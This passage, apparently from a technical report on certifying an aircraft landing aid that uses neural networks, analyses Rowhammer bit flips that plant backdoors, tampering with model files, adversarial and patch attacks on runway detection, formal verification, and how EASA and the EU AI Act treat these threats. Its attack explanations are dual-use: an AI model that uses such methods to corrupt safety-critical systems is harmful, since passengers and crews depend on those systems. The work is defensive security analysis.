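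The same technique can plant a backdoor. In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) changed 10 of the 2.2 million bits in ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on real hardware. The network still classified more than 89% of ordinary test images correctly, and the backdoor worked 92% of the time.

OneFlip, a later attack, needs to change only one bit in the model, according to *ROBBIN* (2026). But *ROBBIN* gives reasons to treat earlier success rates with caution. Only about 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable, and their positions differ from chip to chip. For each place where an attacker can put a page of memory, the chance that a particular bit in that page falls on a vulnerable cell is about 1 in 2,000. The chance that two particular bits in the page both do is about 1 in 4 million. Hammering can also change bits the attacker did not choose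 and so spoil the backdoor. *ROBBIN* concludes that published results typically reflect one favourable outcome on one device.

Researchers have since extended Rowhammer to separate graphics processors. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) changed eight bits on an NVIDIA A6000 with error correction switched off. Changing only the first exponent bit of a 16-bit weight caused accuracy drops of 56% to 80% across five image classifiers: AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3. These models usually score between about 56% and 80% on the standard ImageNet test, so little accuracy can have remained.

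NVIDIA recommended error-correcting memory as the main defence. In these processors, it appears to add a short code to every 16 bytes, which can correct one wrong bit and detect two. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then introduced a way to hammer the target rows much more intensively. With error correction off, this produced between 72,000 and 377,000 changes per gigabyte on four NVIDIA processor models, compared with 16 for GPUHammer.

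This increase matters because double errors rise with the square of the number of changes. If n changes fall at random among W blocks of 16 bytes, the expected number of double errors is about:

n² / 2W

GPUHammer's eight changes were spread across about 34 million blocks, so the chance of a double error was around one in a million. On the most vulnerable processor in the GPUThor tests, about 94,400 changes were spread across 16.8 million blocks. The formula predicts 265 double errors, and Lin and colleagues found 306.

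With error correction on, the A6000 had an average of one uncorrectable error an hour, and each error made the processor unusable until someone reset it. The processor took about 10 milliseconds to shut down after detecting an error, and during that time an attacker could use the corrupted data to gain full control of the computer.

### Could this happen in an aircraft?

None of these experiments used avionics. Lin and colleagues assumed the attacker could already run programs on the same graphics processor, as a cloud customer might. The landing aid would run a fixed set of approved software, and passengers could not start programs on it. Someone who installed a program there could probably find an easier way to interfere with the guidance than hammering the memory.

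The risk is greater if the landing aid shares a computer with less critical applications, because an attacker might compromise one of those. Partitioning normally isolates applications by giving each its own memory and processor time. But in a Rowhammer attack, the hostile program accesses only its own memory, and the electrical disturbance reaches memory that belongs to other applications. Limiting the program's processor time may not help either, because the memory in these graphics processors refreshes its cells about every 22 to 32 milliseconds, and a time slot of that length could be enough for an attack. Designers could keep the weights in memory chips that no other application uses.

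The choice of processor also matters. EASA found that ordinary processors with certification evidence were too slow for computer vision networks. Graphics processors are fast enough but hard to certify, because their makers keep many details secret. Custom chips give designers more control over memory, but someone still has to test it for vulnerabilities.

Error-correcting memory is still worthwhile because it repairs isolated changes, including those caused by cosmic radiation. A sudden rise in corrected errors could also be a sign of an attack. But if the processor shuts down after an uncorrectable error, the pilot loses the guidance, which may be what the attacker wants.

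Keeping the weights secret may not prevent such attacks, since *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) concerns attackers who do not know the weights. The paper also cites experiments that changed memory cells with a laser, but those are physical attacks and therefore not IUEI. An assessor could reasonably rate a Rowhammer attack as very difficult for a landing aid on its own computer, but if the computer is shared, the applicant would need evidence about the actual memory chips.

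### Semantics preservation

Rounding usually makes a converted model's outputs differ slightly from those of the trained model. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA, proposes a way to decide how much difference is acceptable. It defines semantics preservation as keeping the properties that developers verified in the trained model.

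Let E₁ be the trained model's mean absolute error, R the highest error the designers allow, and ε the largest difference between the outputs of the two models. The converted model's error can be at most E₁ + ε, so it meets the limit if:

ε ≤ R − E₁

One of their models estimates an aircraft's weight. Its error was 0.053 and the limit was 0.07, so the conversion could add at most 0.017. They made similar calculations for seven other performance measures and adopted the strictest limit, 0.008. On an embedded processor, the 32-bit version differed from the trained model by at most 0.0000007 over 4,288 examples. In tests on an ordinary server, a 16-bit floating-point version differed by 0.003 and passed, while a 12-bit integer version differed by 0.02 and failed.

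The method is meant to preserve accuracy, but it also restricts tampering during conversion. Suppose the landing aid's developers allow a difference of one pixel, which corresponds to about 1.4 metres at one kilometre. The position calculation may magnify this error, so they need to check its effect on the guidance. If the effect is small, an attacker who stays within the tolerance on every image can do little harm. The main danger is a change that has a large effect only on images missing from the comparison.

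Developers can reduce this danger by comparing the models on many more images. The images don't need labels, and developers can add boards, stickers or other possible triggers to them. Valot and colleagues caution that the test set may be neither sufficient nor appropriate for verifying an implementation. However, no practical collection can include every trigger. The method also preserves any backdoor already in the trained model.

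A stricter option is to require bit-for-bit identical outputs. Developers then have to reproduce the number format, the order of the calculations and the hardware's rounding. This takes a lot of work, but any difference then needs an explanation, and an attacker can no longer hide a small change among rounding errors.

### Which objectives cover tampering

EASA names only evasion, poisoning and oracle attacks under IS-01, so applicants have to look elsewhere for provisions that apply to tampering. The last column of the table gives an assessment of how much each provision helps.

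| Provision | What the applicant should do | Value against tampering |
|---|---|---|
| LM-06 | Document compression after training and assess its effect | Helps to expose unexplained changes |
| IMP-04 | Identify and validate each conversion, with its tools and hardware | Shows which tools and computers need protection |
| IMP-06 | Verify that conversion has preserved the model's properties | High for the properties tested |
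| IMP-07 | Assess differences between the training and flight platforms | Helps to separate innocent discrepancies from suspicious ones |
| IMP-08 | Measure the converted model's performance on the test set | High for a general loss of accuracy, low for a backdoor |
| CM-01 | Control versions, changes and archives | High if an attacker cannot alter the records |
| DO-326A | Identify assets and threat scenarios, then add security measures | High if the applicant lists the model file and conversion tools as assets |

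Only DO-326A deals directly with deliberate alteration. The other provisions mainly address mistakes, and their wording leaves gaps. For example, EASA's suggested means of compliance for CM-01 lists the data sets and the tools that transform them, but not the model file or the tools that convert it. The objective covers all life-cycle data, so a careful applicant would include both.

Before reusing a model that someone else trained, an applicant should assess its intended behaviour, operating conditions, performance, documentation, licence and development level under RU-01. The list does not include whether anyone could have tampered with the model. IS-01 still applies, so the applicant can treat the supplier and the download as entry points in the PISRA.

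The Aerospace Industries Association accepted that existing standards may help secure the onboard application but thought they were not enough for complete protection. It asked for guidance on protecting deployed models, both on the ground and in the aircraft.

### Scenario B: an altered model file in the landing aid

In scenario B, someone changes the landing aid's weights after training, either at the manufacturer or on a maintenance laptop. The laptop attack is much like the attack on ordinary software described earlier, except that the attacker must also find the right constants in the model file. The same signature check at SAL 3 protects against both.

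An attack at the manufacturer is harder to stop because it can happen before signing. In EASA's example, the developers address the risks of conversion mainly by verifying the final model on the flight hardware. They also keep checksums and production records for every file, from the original data to the trained models. These measures would reveal a shift that affects every runway, but they could miss a backdoor inserted by an employee who can alter both the model and its recorded checksum.

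An assessor could score this attack as difficult to prepare and execute, since the employee needs inside knowledge and has to change the weights without reducing normal accuracy. The window of opportunity may last weeks, from the end of training to the signing of the model. The manufacturer could make the attack harder by having a second team repeat the conversion on separate computers and by giving the signing key only to people who cannot edit the model.

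The prototype's display may reduce the effect of an attack. It shows an enlarged picture of the runway with the detected corners marked, so a pilot might notice marks in the wrong place. The applicant would have to show that pilots check the picture during the descent.

The system also disables its guidance when its estimated uncertainty is high. This gives little protection in scenario B, because the network produces part of that estimate, and someone who can alter its weights might make it output high confidence in a false position. The satellite-position check suggested for scenario A is more useful because it does not depend on the altered weights.

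The prototype's flight tests used uncertified graphics processors. A production version would need different hardware, so the model would have to be converted again. The applicant would then have to repeat the integrity checks and comparisons on the new model file.

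## Adversarial inputs in flight

An attacker who cannot access the training images or the model file may still be able to choose the network's input. The model then runs exactly as it did in testing, but on an input the developers did not try.

Let f be the network, x an ordinary input and δ the attacker's change to it. For a classifier, x + δ is an adversarial input if:

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

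Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest size allowed. Researchers often define the size as the largest change to any single value. With ε = 0.02 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the attacker can then make each pixel up to 0.02 brighter or darker. When a network outputs coordinates, almost any change to the input shifts them slightly, so for the landing aid the first condition becomes |f(x + δ) − f(x)| > r, where r is the largest acceptable shift.

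### How an attacker finds the change

Suppose a runway detector takes only two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, as input. It calculates the score f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ and reports a runway if the score is positive. For the input (0.5, 0.7), the score is 1.5 − 1.4 = 0.1, so the detector reports a runway.

The gradient shows how strongly each input affects the score, and here it is (3, −2). The attacker therefore lowers the score by darkening the first pixel and brightening the second. With ε = 0.05, the input becomes (0.45, 0.75) and the score becomes 1.35 − 1.50 = −0.15, so the model no longer detects the runway. The largest possible drop is ε × (3 + 2), so any ε above 0.02 makes the score negative.

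Random noise is much less effective. If each pixel moved up or down by 0.05 at random, only one of the four combinations would hide the runway. The gap grows with the number of inputs, because an attacker's changes all push the score the same way, while random ones mostly cancel out. With n equally weighted inputs, an attacker can move the score about √n times as far as random noise of the same size typically does. For the 786,432 colour values in the landing aid's images, √n is nearly 900.

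A neural network's gradient changes with the input, so projected gradient descent, a common method, takes many small steps. It recalculates the gradient after each step and trims any change to the input that exceeds ε. The attacker needs the network's weights for this, or a good imitation of the network obtained through an oracle attack.

### Pixels, patches and forged signals

In a digital attack, the attacker alters the image after the camera has captured it, for instance on the link to the processor, and can adjust every pixel precisely. An attacker with full control of the link could also replace the image with a recording of another approach, so a small change is worth the effort only if a monitor or the pilot would notice a large one.

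A physical patch is a printed or painted pattern in the scene. It can completely change the part of the image it covers but doesn't alter the rest, so its area is a more useful limit than ε. The pattern has to work at many distances and angles, in varying light, and in colours a printer can reproduce. Attackers therefore optimise it over many simulated views instead of a single image.

Researchers have built neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, that take in numbers such as the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft rather than images. An attacker would have to forge the signals that supply those numbers, for example by reporting an aircraft that does not exist. A convincing false report could also mislead conventional software, so the attacker may not need to exploit any weakness in the network.

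### Runway detection and taxiing

In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) of Airbus tested a system built much like the landing aid. A network finds the four corners of the runway, and a conventional program calculates the aircraft's position from them. They took 100 images from a public collection and rotated them, as if the aircraft were banking, or changed their contrast. These disturbances occur naturally, but they searched for the worst combination, as an attacker would.

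With rotation of up to 10 degrees and contrast between 0.7 and 1.4 times normal, a gradient-based search raised the median position error to about 500 metres. A global search, which repeatedly divides the range of possible disturbances and concentrates on the parts that could contain the worst case, raised it above 1,000 metres within two seconds per image. The gradient-based search often did worse than trying random values because it got stuck on disturbances that were worse than similar ones but not the worst overall. Testing with it alone would have made the system seem much more robust than it was.

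The error figures are of little use for judging landing safety. The median error was already about 200 metres on undisturbed images, and the researchers counted a position as acceptable if it was off by less than 1,000 metres. They also scored a missed runway as an error of 5,000 metres, which mixes lost guidance with false guidance, and a safety assessor would need separate figures for the two. The researchers did not test patches or changes to individual pixels.

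In *GUARDIAN*, Rober, Rose and How (2026) carried out a digital attack on a taxiing aircraft in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. A network estimated the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline using images of only 8 by 16 pixels, and a controller turned the wheel by 0.74 degrees for every metre of estimated offset. A false offset of five metres would therefore turn the wheel by 3.7 degrees, and at the simulated speed of 5 metres per second, the aircraft would turn by about 3.7 degrees every second.

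The attackers used projected gradient descent with ε = 0.021. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about five of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image. The aircraft went past the runway edge, ten metres from the centreline. The experiment shows that small errors in successive images can add up to a dangerous movement. However, the paper reports only one attacked run and no success rate, and the attackers knew all the model's weights.

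Earlier work on this kind of network looked mainly for natural failures. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes simulated tests that required TaxiNet, a Boeing prototype, to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. In a similar simulation, *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) used images adjusted to have the same average brightness, partly to limit what an attacker could do. This would stop someone from brightening the whole image, but not from using the two-pixel attack above, whose changes cancel out and leave the average the same.

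### Printed patches seen from the air

Most experiments with real cameras have tested the detection of vehicles from above. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, optimised patterns to lower a detector's confidence that a car was present. They penalised hard-to-print colours and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. They tested a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof, and strips 3.2 metres long on the ground around it.

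The table shows the detector's average precision after the researchers inserted the patterns digitally. This score falls when the detector misses cars or reports false ones, and it was 56.22% without any pattern. The last column shows the detector's confidence, as a percentage of its confidence without a pattern, for printed patterns filmed from a building at a height of about 40 metres and from a drone at 60 metres.

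| Placement | Optimised pattern | Random pattern | Confidence when filmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 5.98% | 20.01% | 20–75% |
| Three strips around the car | 7.46% | 27.28% | 43–75% |
| Two strips beside the car | 10.85% | 39.65% | – |

Woo and Lee attribute the loss of precision mainly to the optimised patterns. But on the roof, a random pattern alone accounts for 36 of the 50 points lost, so much of the loss comes from simply covering the car. Their summary gives a range of 20% to 34% for the filmed roof patterns, but this leaves out the drone footage, in which confidence ranged from 21% to 75%. The table of filmed results cites another publication, so those measurements may be older than the paper.

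In an earlier study, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), printed patches "completely failed" to cause errors in a different detector. The study also found such attacks difficult to carry out and noted that ordinary camouflage was a proven alternative. Together, the results suggest that printed patches can work from the air, but that success depends heavily on the detector and the conditions.

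A landing camera is a harder target because it starts much farther away. To look as large from one kilometre as the roof sheet did from 60 metres, a pattern would have to measure about 20 by 14 metres. At 300 metres, 6 by 4 metres would be enough.

The viewing angle also matters, because the vehicle cameras looked down on the patterns, whereas an aircraft on a three-degree approach sees the ground almost edge-on. From that angle, a pattern painted on flat ground looks about 19 times shorter than it is, so it would have to be about 270 metres long to look as tall as a 14-metre upright board. An upright board would work better for an attacker, but airport staff would notice it more easily. These figures indicate the scale of the problem rather than a minimum size, because an effective pattern need not look as large as the roof sheet.

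### LM-13-1 and the robustness objectives

In IS-03, EASA refers applicants to "MOC LM-13-1" for evidence that defences against evasion work. It evidently means the passage labelled "MOC LM-13", which describes how to check the trained model in adverse conditions. The table shows how this objective relates to the neighbouring ones.

| Objective | Model tested | What the tests cover |
|---|---|---|
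| LM-12 | Trained | Expected fluctuations in the input, such as sensor noise |
| LM-13 | Trained | Extreme conditions, inputs outside the design domain, adversarial cases |
| IMP-09 | Converted | The same fluctuations as LM-12 |
| IMP-10 | Converted | The same as LM-13, but without the adversarial cases |

EASA describes adversarial test cases as "not based on the requirements" but which may affect the expected behaviour. This is broader than the mathematical definition, since it sets no limit ε on the perturbation and does not exclude patches or rotated images. Such testing also resembles refutation under DO-356A, so an applicant could use the results of one set of attacks for both.

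EASA does not specify how strong the attacks must be. Theau and Ducoffe's results support requiring at least a random search and a global search alongside a gradient-based one. If the attacks change pixels, the applicant should also justify the chosen ε by what an attacker could do to the camera feed.

EASA suggests using optimisation tools to imitate an adversary, adding the harmful inputs the tools find to the training data, and retraining the model. Retraining usually helps against similar attacks. Testers should hold back some attack methods until the final model is ready, so that the last test is independent.

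The landing aid example in EASA's paper gives different evidence for LM-13. The developers used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence the network's answer. A map might show that the network relies on an object beside the runway, which would be a good place for an attacker to put a pattern. The developers also calculated how errors in the corners affect the aircraft's estimated position. Both analyses help testers design attacks, but testers still need to carry out the attacks.

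### What formal verification proves

Attack testing can prove that a network is vulnerable but not that it is safe, however many attacks fail. Formal verification covers every input in a defined set, including those that no tester would try.

Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, applied it to a prototype Airbus network that recognises aircraft, vehicles and people during taxiing. They took images from real flights. For each image x₀ that the network classified correctly, they asked whether the following local robustness property was true:

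f(x) = f(x₀) for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε

The verifier finds an input that breaks the property, proves that none exists, or runs out of time. For the two-pixel detector, the proof is that a change of size ε can lower the score by at most 5ε, so the detector still reports the runway for every ε below 0.02.

A real network of these neurons is harder to verify because each neuron follows one formula when its sum is positive and outputs zero otherwise. The Airbus network has about 8,000 of them, which allows up to 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ combinations of the two cases. A verifier can rule out huge groups of combinations at once, but some checks still take hours.

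Elboher and colleagues used 1,145 correctly classified images, each reduced to 32 by 32 grey pixels. They allowed 6.25 hours for each question and 80 hours for each image. For noise and brightness, the analysis finished in time for 1,097 of the images. They saved a lot of work by reusing earlier answers, since a network that withstands a disturbance of a certain size also withstands every smaller one of the same kind.

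The network was considerably more sensitive to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. This may be because the effects of brightening pixels together partly cancel, while noise changes each pixel separately. In the two-pixel detector, making both pixels 0.05 brighter raises the score by only 0.05, but changing each pixel by 0.05 in whichever direction reduces the score lowers it by 0.25.

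Such a proof applies only to one image and its close neighbours, so it does not cover a runway or a vehicle that is missing from the collection. It also does not cover the 197 test images that the network got wrong, and a network can give the same wrong answer for an image and all its close neighbours. Patches are not covered either, because a patch changes a few pixels by far more than ε. A verifier would have to consider 254,016 positions to cover a patch of 9 by 9 pixels anywhere in one of the landing aid's images.

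The other limit on formal verification is scale. The landing aid's images contain 768 times as many values as those in the Airbus study. EASA considers formal methods promising but "limited to local evaluations" in current research. Durand and colleagues wrote in 2023 that formal verifiers had succeeded on ACAS Xu but could not handle realistic aerospace models. The ACAS Xu networks have about 300 neurons each and five inputs, so a verifier can cover a whole range of encounters, such as every slower aircraft beyond a certain distance, instead of just the inputs close to one example.

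More recent work lets verifiers handle more kinds of change. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) calculated limits on each pixel's value as the camera moves or turns, so that a verifier can check every camera position within a range. Their method assumes a mostly flat scene, which suits a runway. It ran up to 89% faster than earlier work and revealed weaknesses to camera motion in a network that classifies runway images. Kouvaros and colleagues, cited in *LARD 2.0* (2026), formally verified networks that find reference points for estimating an aircraft's position.

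Rober and colleagues ran verification while the aircraft was moving. Their safety filter calculates every position the aircraft could be in if an attacker has changed the image by no more than ε. If the planned steering could be unsafe from any of those positions, the filter overrides it. Each calculation took about 0.03 seconds, and the filter kept the simulated aircraft on the runway during the attack described above. However, ε must be chosen in advance, and the guarantee does not cover an attacker who makes a larger change, for instance with a patch.

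### Does DO-326A cover a painted pattern?

DO-326A excludes physical attacks, but the definition of intentional unauthorized electronic interaction (IUEI) includes forged data. Painting a misleading pattern beside a runway is arguably both a physical attack and a way of forging data.

The pattern is arguably forged data because the attacker uses it to make the aircraft's computer accept false information through one of its own interfaces, the camera. A forged radio message does the same, and the definition covers such a message even if the attacker never touches the aircraft. The pattern does not damage anything and may mean nothing to a person, so its only function is to mislead a computer. The security process is also suited to judging the pattern, because assessors consider what an attacker must know, have and do.

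On the other hand, paint is not electronic, and the camera sends an accurate picture of what is in front of it. If any object that misleads a sensor counted as an electronic interaction, the exclusion of physical attacks would exclude very little. The definition already leaves out radio jamming, which is closer to being electronic than paint is. Building materials or an advertisement near the runway can also create similar patterns by accident. On this view, engineers should treat the pattern as an environmental condition, include it in the operational design domain and show under LM-13 that the network handles it.

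That solution covers the advertisement but not a pattern that an attacker puts up deliberately. The FAA's definition of external events excludes sabotage, so a safety assessment under section 25.1309 can leave out a deliberate pattern. A narrow reading of intentional unauthorized electronic interaction (IUEI) then leaves it out of the security assessment too. Guards and fences still protect the airport, but an attacker may be able to put up a board in a field outside it.

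The boundary also produces odd results. If an attacker hacks the computer controlling an electronic billboard to display the pattern, the attack fits the definition of IUEI, which covers the effects of external systems on the aircraft. The same pattern on a wooden board might not fit the definition. Projecting the pattern onto a hangar wall is an intermediate case, and a laser that only dazzles the camera resembles jamming.

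EASA's wording favours including the pattern but does not settle the question. In IS-01, EASA asks applicants to consider attackers who manipulate the learning algorithm's inputs, without distinguishing physical changes, such as paint, from digital changes to pixels. However, EASA bases the whole section on IUEI and AMC 20-42, and a concept paper cannot widen the scope of a binding rule. *Impact of Security Measures on Safety*, a study EASA commissioned from a consortium under CAA International, comes from a project on how design requirements protect against physical and information security threats, but it does not necessarily express the agency's view.

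It is safer for an applicant to include the pattern in the PISRA as a threat scenario, because only the security process assumes an opponent who looks for the worst case. The extra work is modest if the applicant already has to test for evasion. The applicant should state this interpretation in the security plan so that EASA can accept or correct it before the tests begin. Safety assessors can still deal with patterns not intended as attacks under the robustness objectives.

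### Failure rates and duplicate networks

A failure rate averaged over normal approaches does not limit how often an attack can succeed. If an attacker puts up a pattern at a runway and it works every time, the failure rate there is 100% until the pattern is removed.

Even an unreliable pattern can succeed eventually, because every equipped aircraft that lands there gives it another chance. If it works on 5% of approaches, the chance that it works at least once in 100 approaches is:

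1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

Running the same model on two computers gives no protection against adversarial images, because an image that causes an error in one copy causes the same error in the other. A second camera on the same aircraft adds little protection, because it sees a board displaying such an image from almost the same angle as the first.

Two different networks are better, but their combined failure rate depends on how often the second fails when the first has already failed:

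P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails | A fails)

If two networks are each wrong on 1% of ordinary images and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.01% of images. But if a pattern designed against the first network fools it 90% of the time, and also fools the second in 40% of those cases, both fail 36% of the time. These attack figures are invented, but patterns designed for one network often work on others trained for the same task. An attacker with copies of both networks can also optimise one pattern against the pair. Testers should therefore measure the second network's errors during attacks on the first, and then attack both together.

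### Scenario C: a manipulated scene or camera feed

In scenario C, an attacker changes the input to the landing aid's network during the approach. Attacks on the camera feed and attacks on the scene need separate assessments because they require different skills and defences.

An attacker might alter the feed by fitting a small device between the camera and the processor. Fitting it requires physical access, but the device then modifies information electronically, so the attack counts as IUEI. The device could replay images from a steeper or shallower approach, which requires no knowledge of neural networks. The designers can prevent this by having the camera add a cryptographic code and a running number to every image. The processor would reject altered images because the code no longer matches, and replayed ones because the number is out of date. The feed carries only about 8 million bytes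 a second at ten images a second, so the extra calculation should be manageable. An attacker would then have to break into the camera or steal its key.

These codes do not protect against a misleading board beside the runway, because the camera would authenticate its picture of the board. In 2023, Durand and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone would manipulate images on the scale of an airport. The size and viewing angle that a pattern needs make this view more convincing for the early part of the approach than for the last few hundred metres.

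Woo and Lee's patterns made a detector less confident that it had seen a car. The equivalent attack on the landing aid would make the runway disappear from the display, which the pilot would notice. To cause the threat condition, the attacker has to shift the four corners and keep the guidance believable as the board grows larger in every image. The tracking and filtering software combines successive images, which makes sudden shifts less effective.

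*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a survey, describes a study in which existing attacks hid objects from a car's detector but failed to affect the car's behaviour, because their designers had not taken enough account of the vehicle's physical properties. When the researchers accounted for these properties, the success rate rose by about 70%. If a simple attack failed against the complete landing aid, the result would therefore be encouraging but not conclusive.

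The four corners can also be checked against each other. They give eight coordinates, while the aircraft's position and attitude have only six unknowns, so arbitrary corner errors usually produce a runway of impossible shape. *LARD 2.0* mentions a landing system with a monitor based on a similar principle from satellite navigation, where receivers check whether redundant measurements agree. An attacker can still defeat the check by moving all four corners to match another possible position. The main defence would then be the comparison with satellite positions suggested for scenario A, which the board does not affect. An attacker would have to forge the satellite signals as well, but the comparison becomes less sensitive close to the runway.

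An assessor could score the scene attack as difficult to prepare, because the attacker needs a copy of the model, considerable expertise and some way to practise. Putting up the finished board takes little skill, and anyone could reuse a published design against other aircraft that carry the same model. The window of opportunity lasts until someone removes the board.

To support a lower risk rating, the applicant could first add attack patterns digitally to recorded approaches, run them with the tracking, filtering and monitors active, and measure the error in metres instead of pixels. It should report lost guidance separately from false guidance. It could then put the strongest patterns on real boards beside a quiet runway and fly approaches with a second pilot who ignores the display. Without such tests, the applicant could reasonably argue that a board is more likely to remove the guidance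 than to falsify it, but would have little evidence for rating the false-guidance attack as extremely difficult.

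## From guidance to binding rules, 2024 to 2026

EASA's machine-learning objectives bind an applicant only if the agency writes them into the special conditions for a project. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, gave EASA a reason to turn the objectives into general rules. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, but by then it had chosen a softer kind of rule than it first planned.

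### How the AI Act reaches aircraft

Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, covering risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Aircraft makers do not have to meet these requirements directly. As EASA (2026) explained in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, Article 108 amends Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the basic European law on civil aviation. When the Commission makes rules under that law for AI systems that serve as safety components, it must take the high-risk requirements into account.

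According to EASA's *MAB Minutes of the Meeting* (2025), from a meeting with member states that November, Article 108 covers airworthiness, drones and air traffic management. When France asked about the scope of the Act, EASA replied that it wanted aviation-specific rules so that the industry would not have to comply with the broader Act. The makers of the landing aid would then show EASA, as part of ordinary certification, that they meet an aviation version of the requirements.

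Taking a requirement into account is a weaker obligation than complying with it, so EASA can adapt the Act to aviation's methods, for instance by letting a PISRA serve as the security risk assessment. EASA could also omit a detail in the Act, and the applicant would probably have no separate duty to supply it.

### What Article 15(5) requires

Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the protection must address data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

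Model poisoning here means altering a pre-trained component that developers use in training. For example, the landing aid's developers might start with a network that another company trained on everyday photographs, then train it further on runway images. A backdoor in the original network might survive the extra training. Model tampering in the earlier sense, such as changing the finished weights on a maintenance laptop, is not on the list, but the general duty to withstand attacks covers it. Confidentiality attacks are attempts to extract secrets about the model or its data, so they include many oracle attacks.

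For each kind of attack, the Act calls for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. The table shows what these measures could mean for poisoned runway images. The last column is an assessment of which European aviation provisions come closest to each measure.

| Measure | Example for the landing aid | Closest aviation provision |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Restrict who can change the images | IS-02, Part-IS |
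| Detect | Compare marked runway corners with surveyed positions | IS-02 for the images, Part-IS for the intrusion |
| Respond | Isolate the image store and stop the release of new models | Part-IS |
| Resolve | Restore clean images and retrain the network | Part-IS for the store, design-change rules for the network |
| Control | Check the guidance against satellite positions | AMC 20-42, IS-02 |

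Existing provisions therefore cover most of the Article, but they split the work between the certification team and the company's security staff. A company could prepare good evidence for prevention and still have no agreed procedure for withdrawing a model after an intrusion.

The aviation definition is wider in one respect, because IUEI covers unauthorised human action by anyone, including an employee who deliberately marks runway corners in the wrong place. That employee is not obviously a "third party" under the Act. EASA would weaken the present position if it copied the Act's wording without keeping insiders in scope.

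Article 15(5) sets no test or pass mark. It does not specify how strong an adversarial attack testers should try or how often the system may fail, and these omissions are also the main gaps in IS-03.

### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act before most of the high-risk requirements took effect. The proposal, reproduced in Riigikantselei's *Euroopa Komisjoni digiõiguse lihtsustamise Omnibus pakett* (2025), an Estonian government file, cites delays in appointing national authorities and a lack of harmonised standards, which are European standards that give companies a recognised way to meet a law. The Commission expected higher compliance costs and slower innovation without these standards.

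Parliament and the Council agreed on a text, which Parliament adopted in June 2026 in its resolution *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026), a summary by the European transport technology partnership ERTICO, gives the new dates. The requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that manage traffic infrastructure, apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

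The requirements apply to aircraft through aviation rules, so neither date by itself creates a new duty for aircraft makers. The delay mostly gives EASA time to finish those rules.

The Omnibus also amends the aviation regulation. According to ERTICO, the purpose is to evaluate AI in safety-critical aviation functions consistently and in line with the high-risk rules. EASA had told member states that it was working with the Commission to extend Article 108 to other areas, such as continuing airworthiness, which includes maintenance. It wanted to use aviation's existing oversight there too. Such an extension would affect products like an AI system that looks for cracks in photographs of engine blades.

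ERTICO reports that systems used solely for convenience, performance optimisation or general assistance no longer count as high-risk safety components under the Act. EASA describes Level 1 AI as assistance, so an applicant might claim that a Level 1 landing aid is exempt. That claim looks weak if false guidance could lead the pilot below the correct path, because the system then provides more than general assistance. In any case, CS provisions and AMC 20-42 depend on the effect of an attack, not on the Act's classification.

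### From "Part AI" to detailed specifications

EASA opened its rulemaking task on AI, RMT.0742, in June 2024. The terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 2 of the concept paper and begin with a "regulatory framework" for trustworthy AI. EASA first planned a new set of rules called Part AI. By November 2025 it had cancelled that plan in favour of detailed specifications, which are technical requirements that the agency issues itself. EASA called this "a soft law approach" and said it gave aviation the flexibility and proportionality it needed.

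Part-IS is a regulation, so it binds every organisation within its scope. A detailed specification probably binds an applicant only if another rule or the project's certification basis requires compliance with it.

EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) divides the task into four parts. An opinion is EASA's formal advice to the Commission, which then adopts the binding act.

| Part of the task | Consultation | Opinion | Commission act | EASA decision |
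|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed specifications for trustworthy AI | Late 2025 | None | None | 2027 |
| General AMC and guidance | Third quarter of 2025 | None | None | 2027 |
| Changes for airworthiness, drones and air traffic management | Early 2026 | 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Changes for other areas, such as aerodromes | Late 2026 | 2028 | 2028 | None |

Only the last two parts involve Commission acts, so any new binding requirements would have to come from those parts. EASA told member states that even in those parts it would make the changes mostly through guidance.

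The plan and the terms of reference both list Part-IS among the rules the task may change, but they name only Regulation 2023/203, which covers airlines, maintenance organisations and others. Design and production companies, which are the most likely to train a model for an aircraft, come under Regulation 2022/1645, which neither document lists. EASA could still add duties for these companies through the general regulation on design and production approvals, which both documents list. Otherwise, any AI-specific addition to Part-IS might apply to the airline that uses the landing aid but not to the company that trained it.

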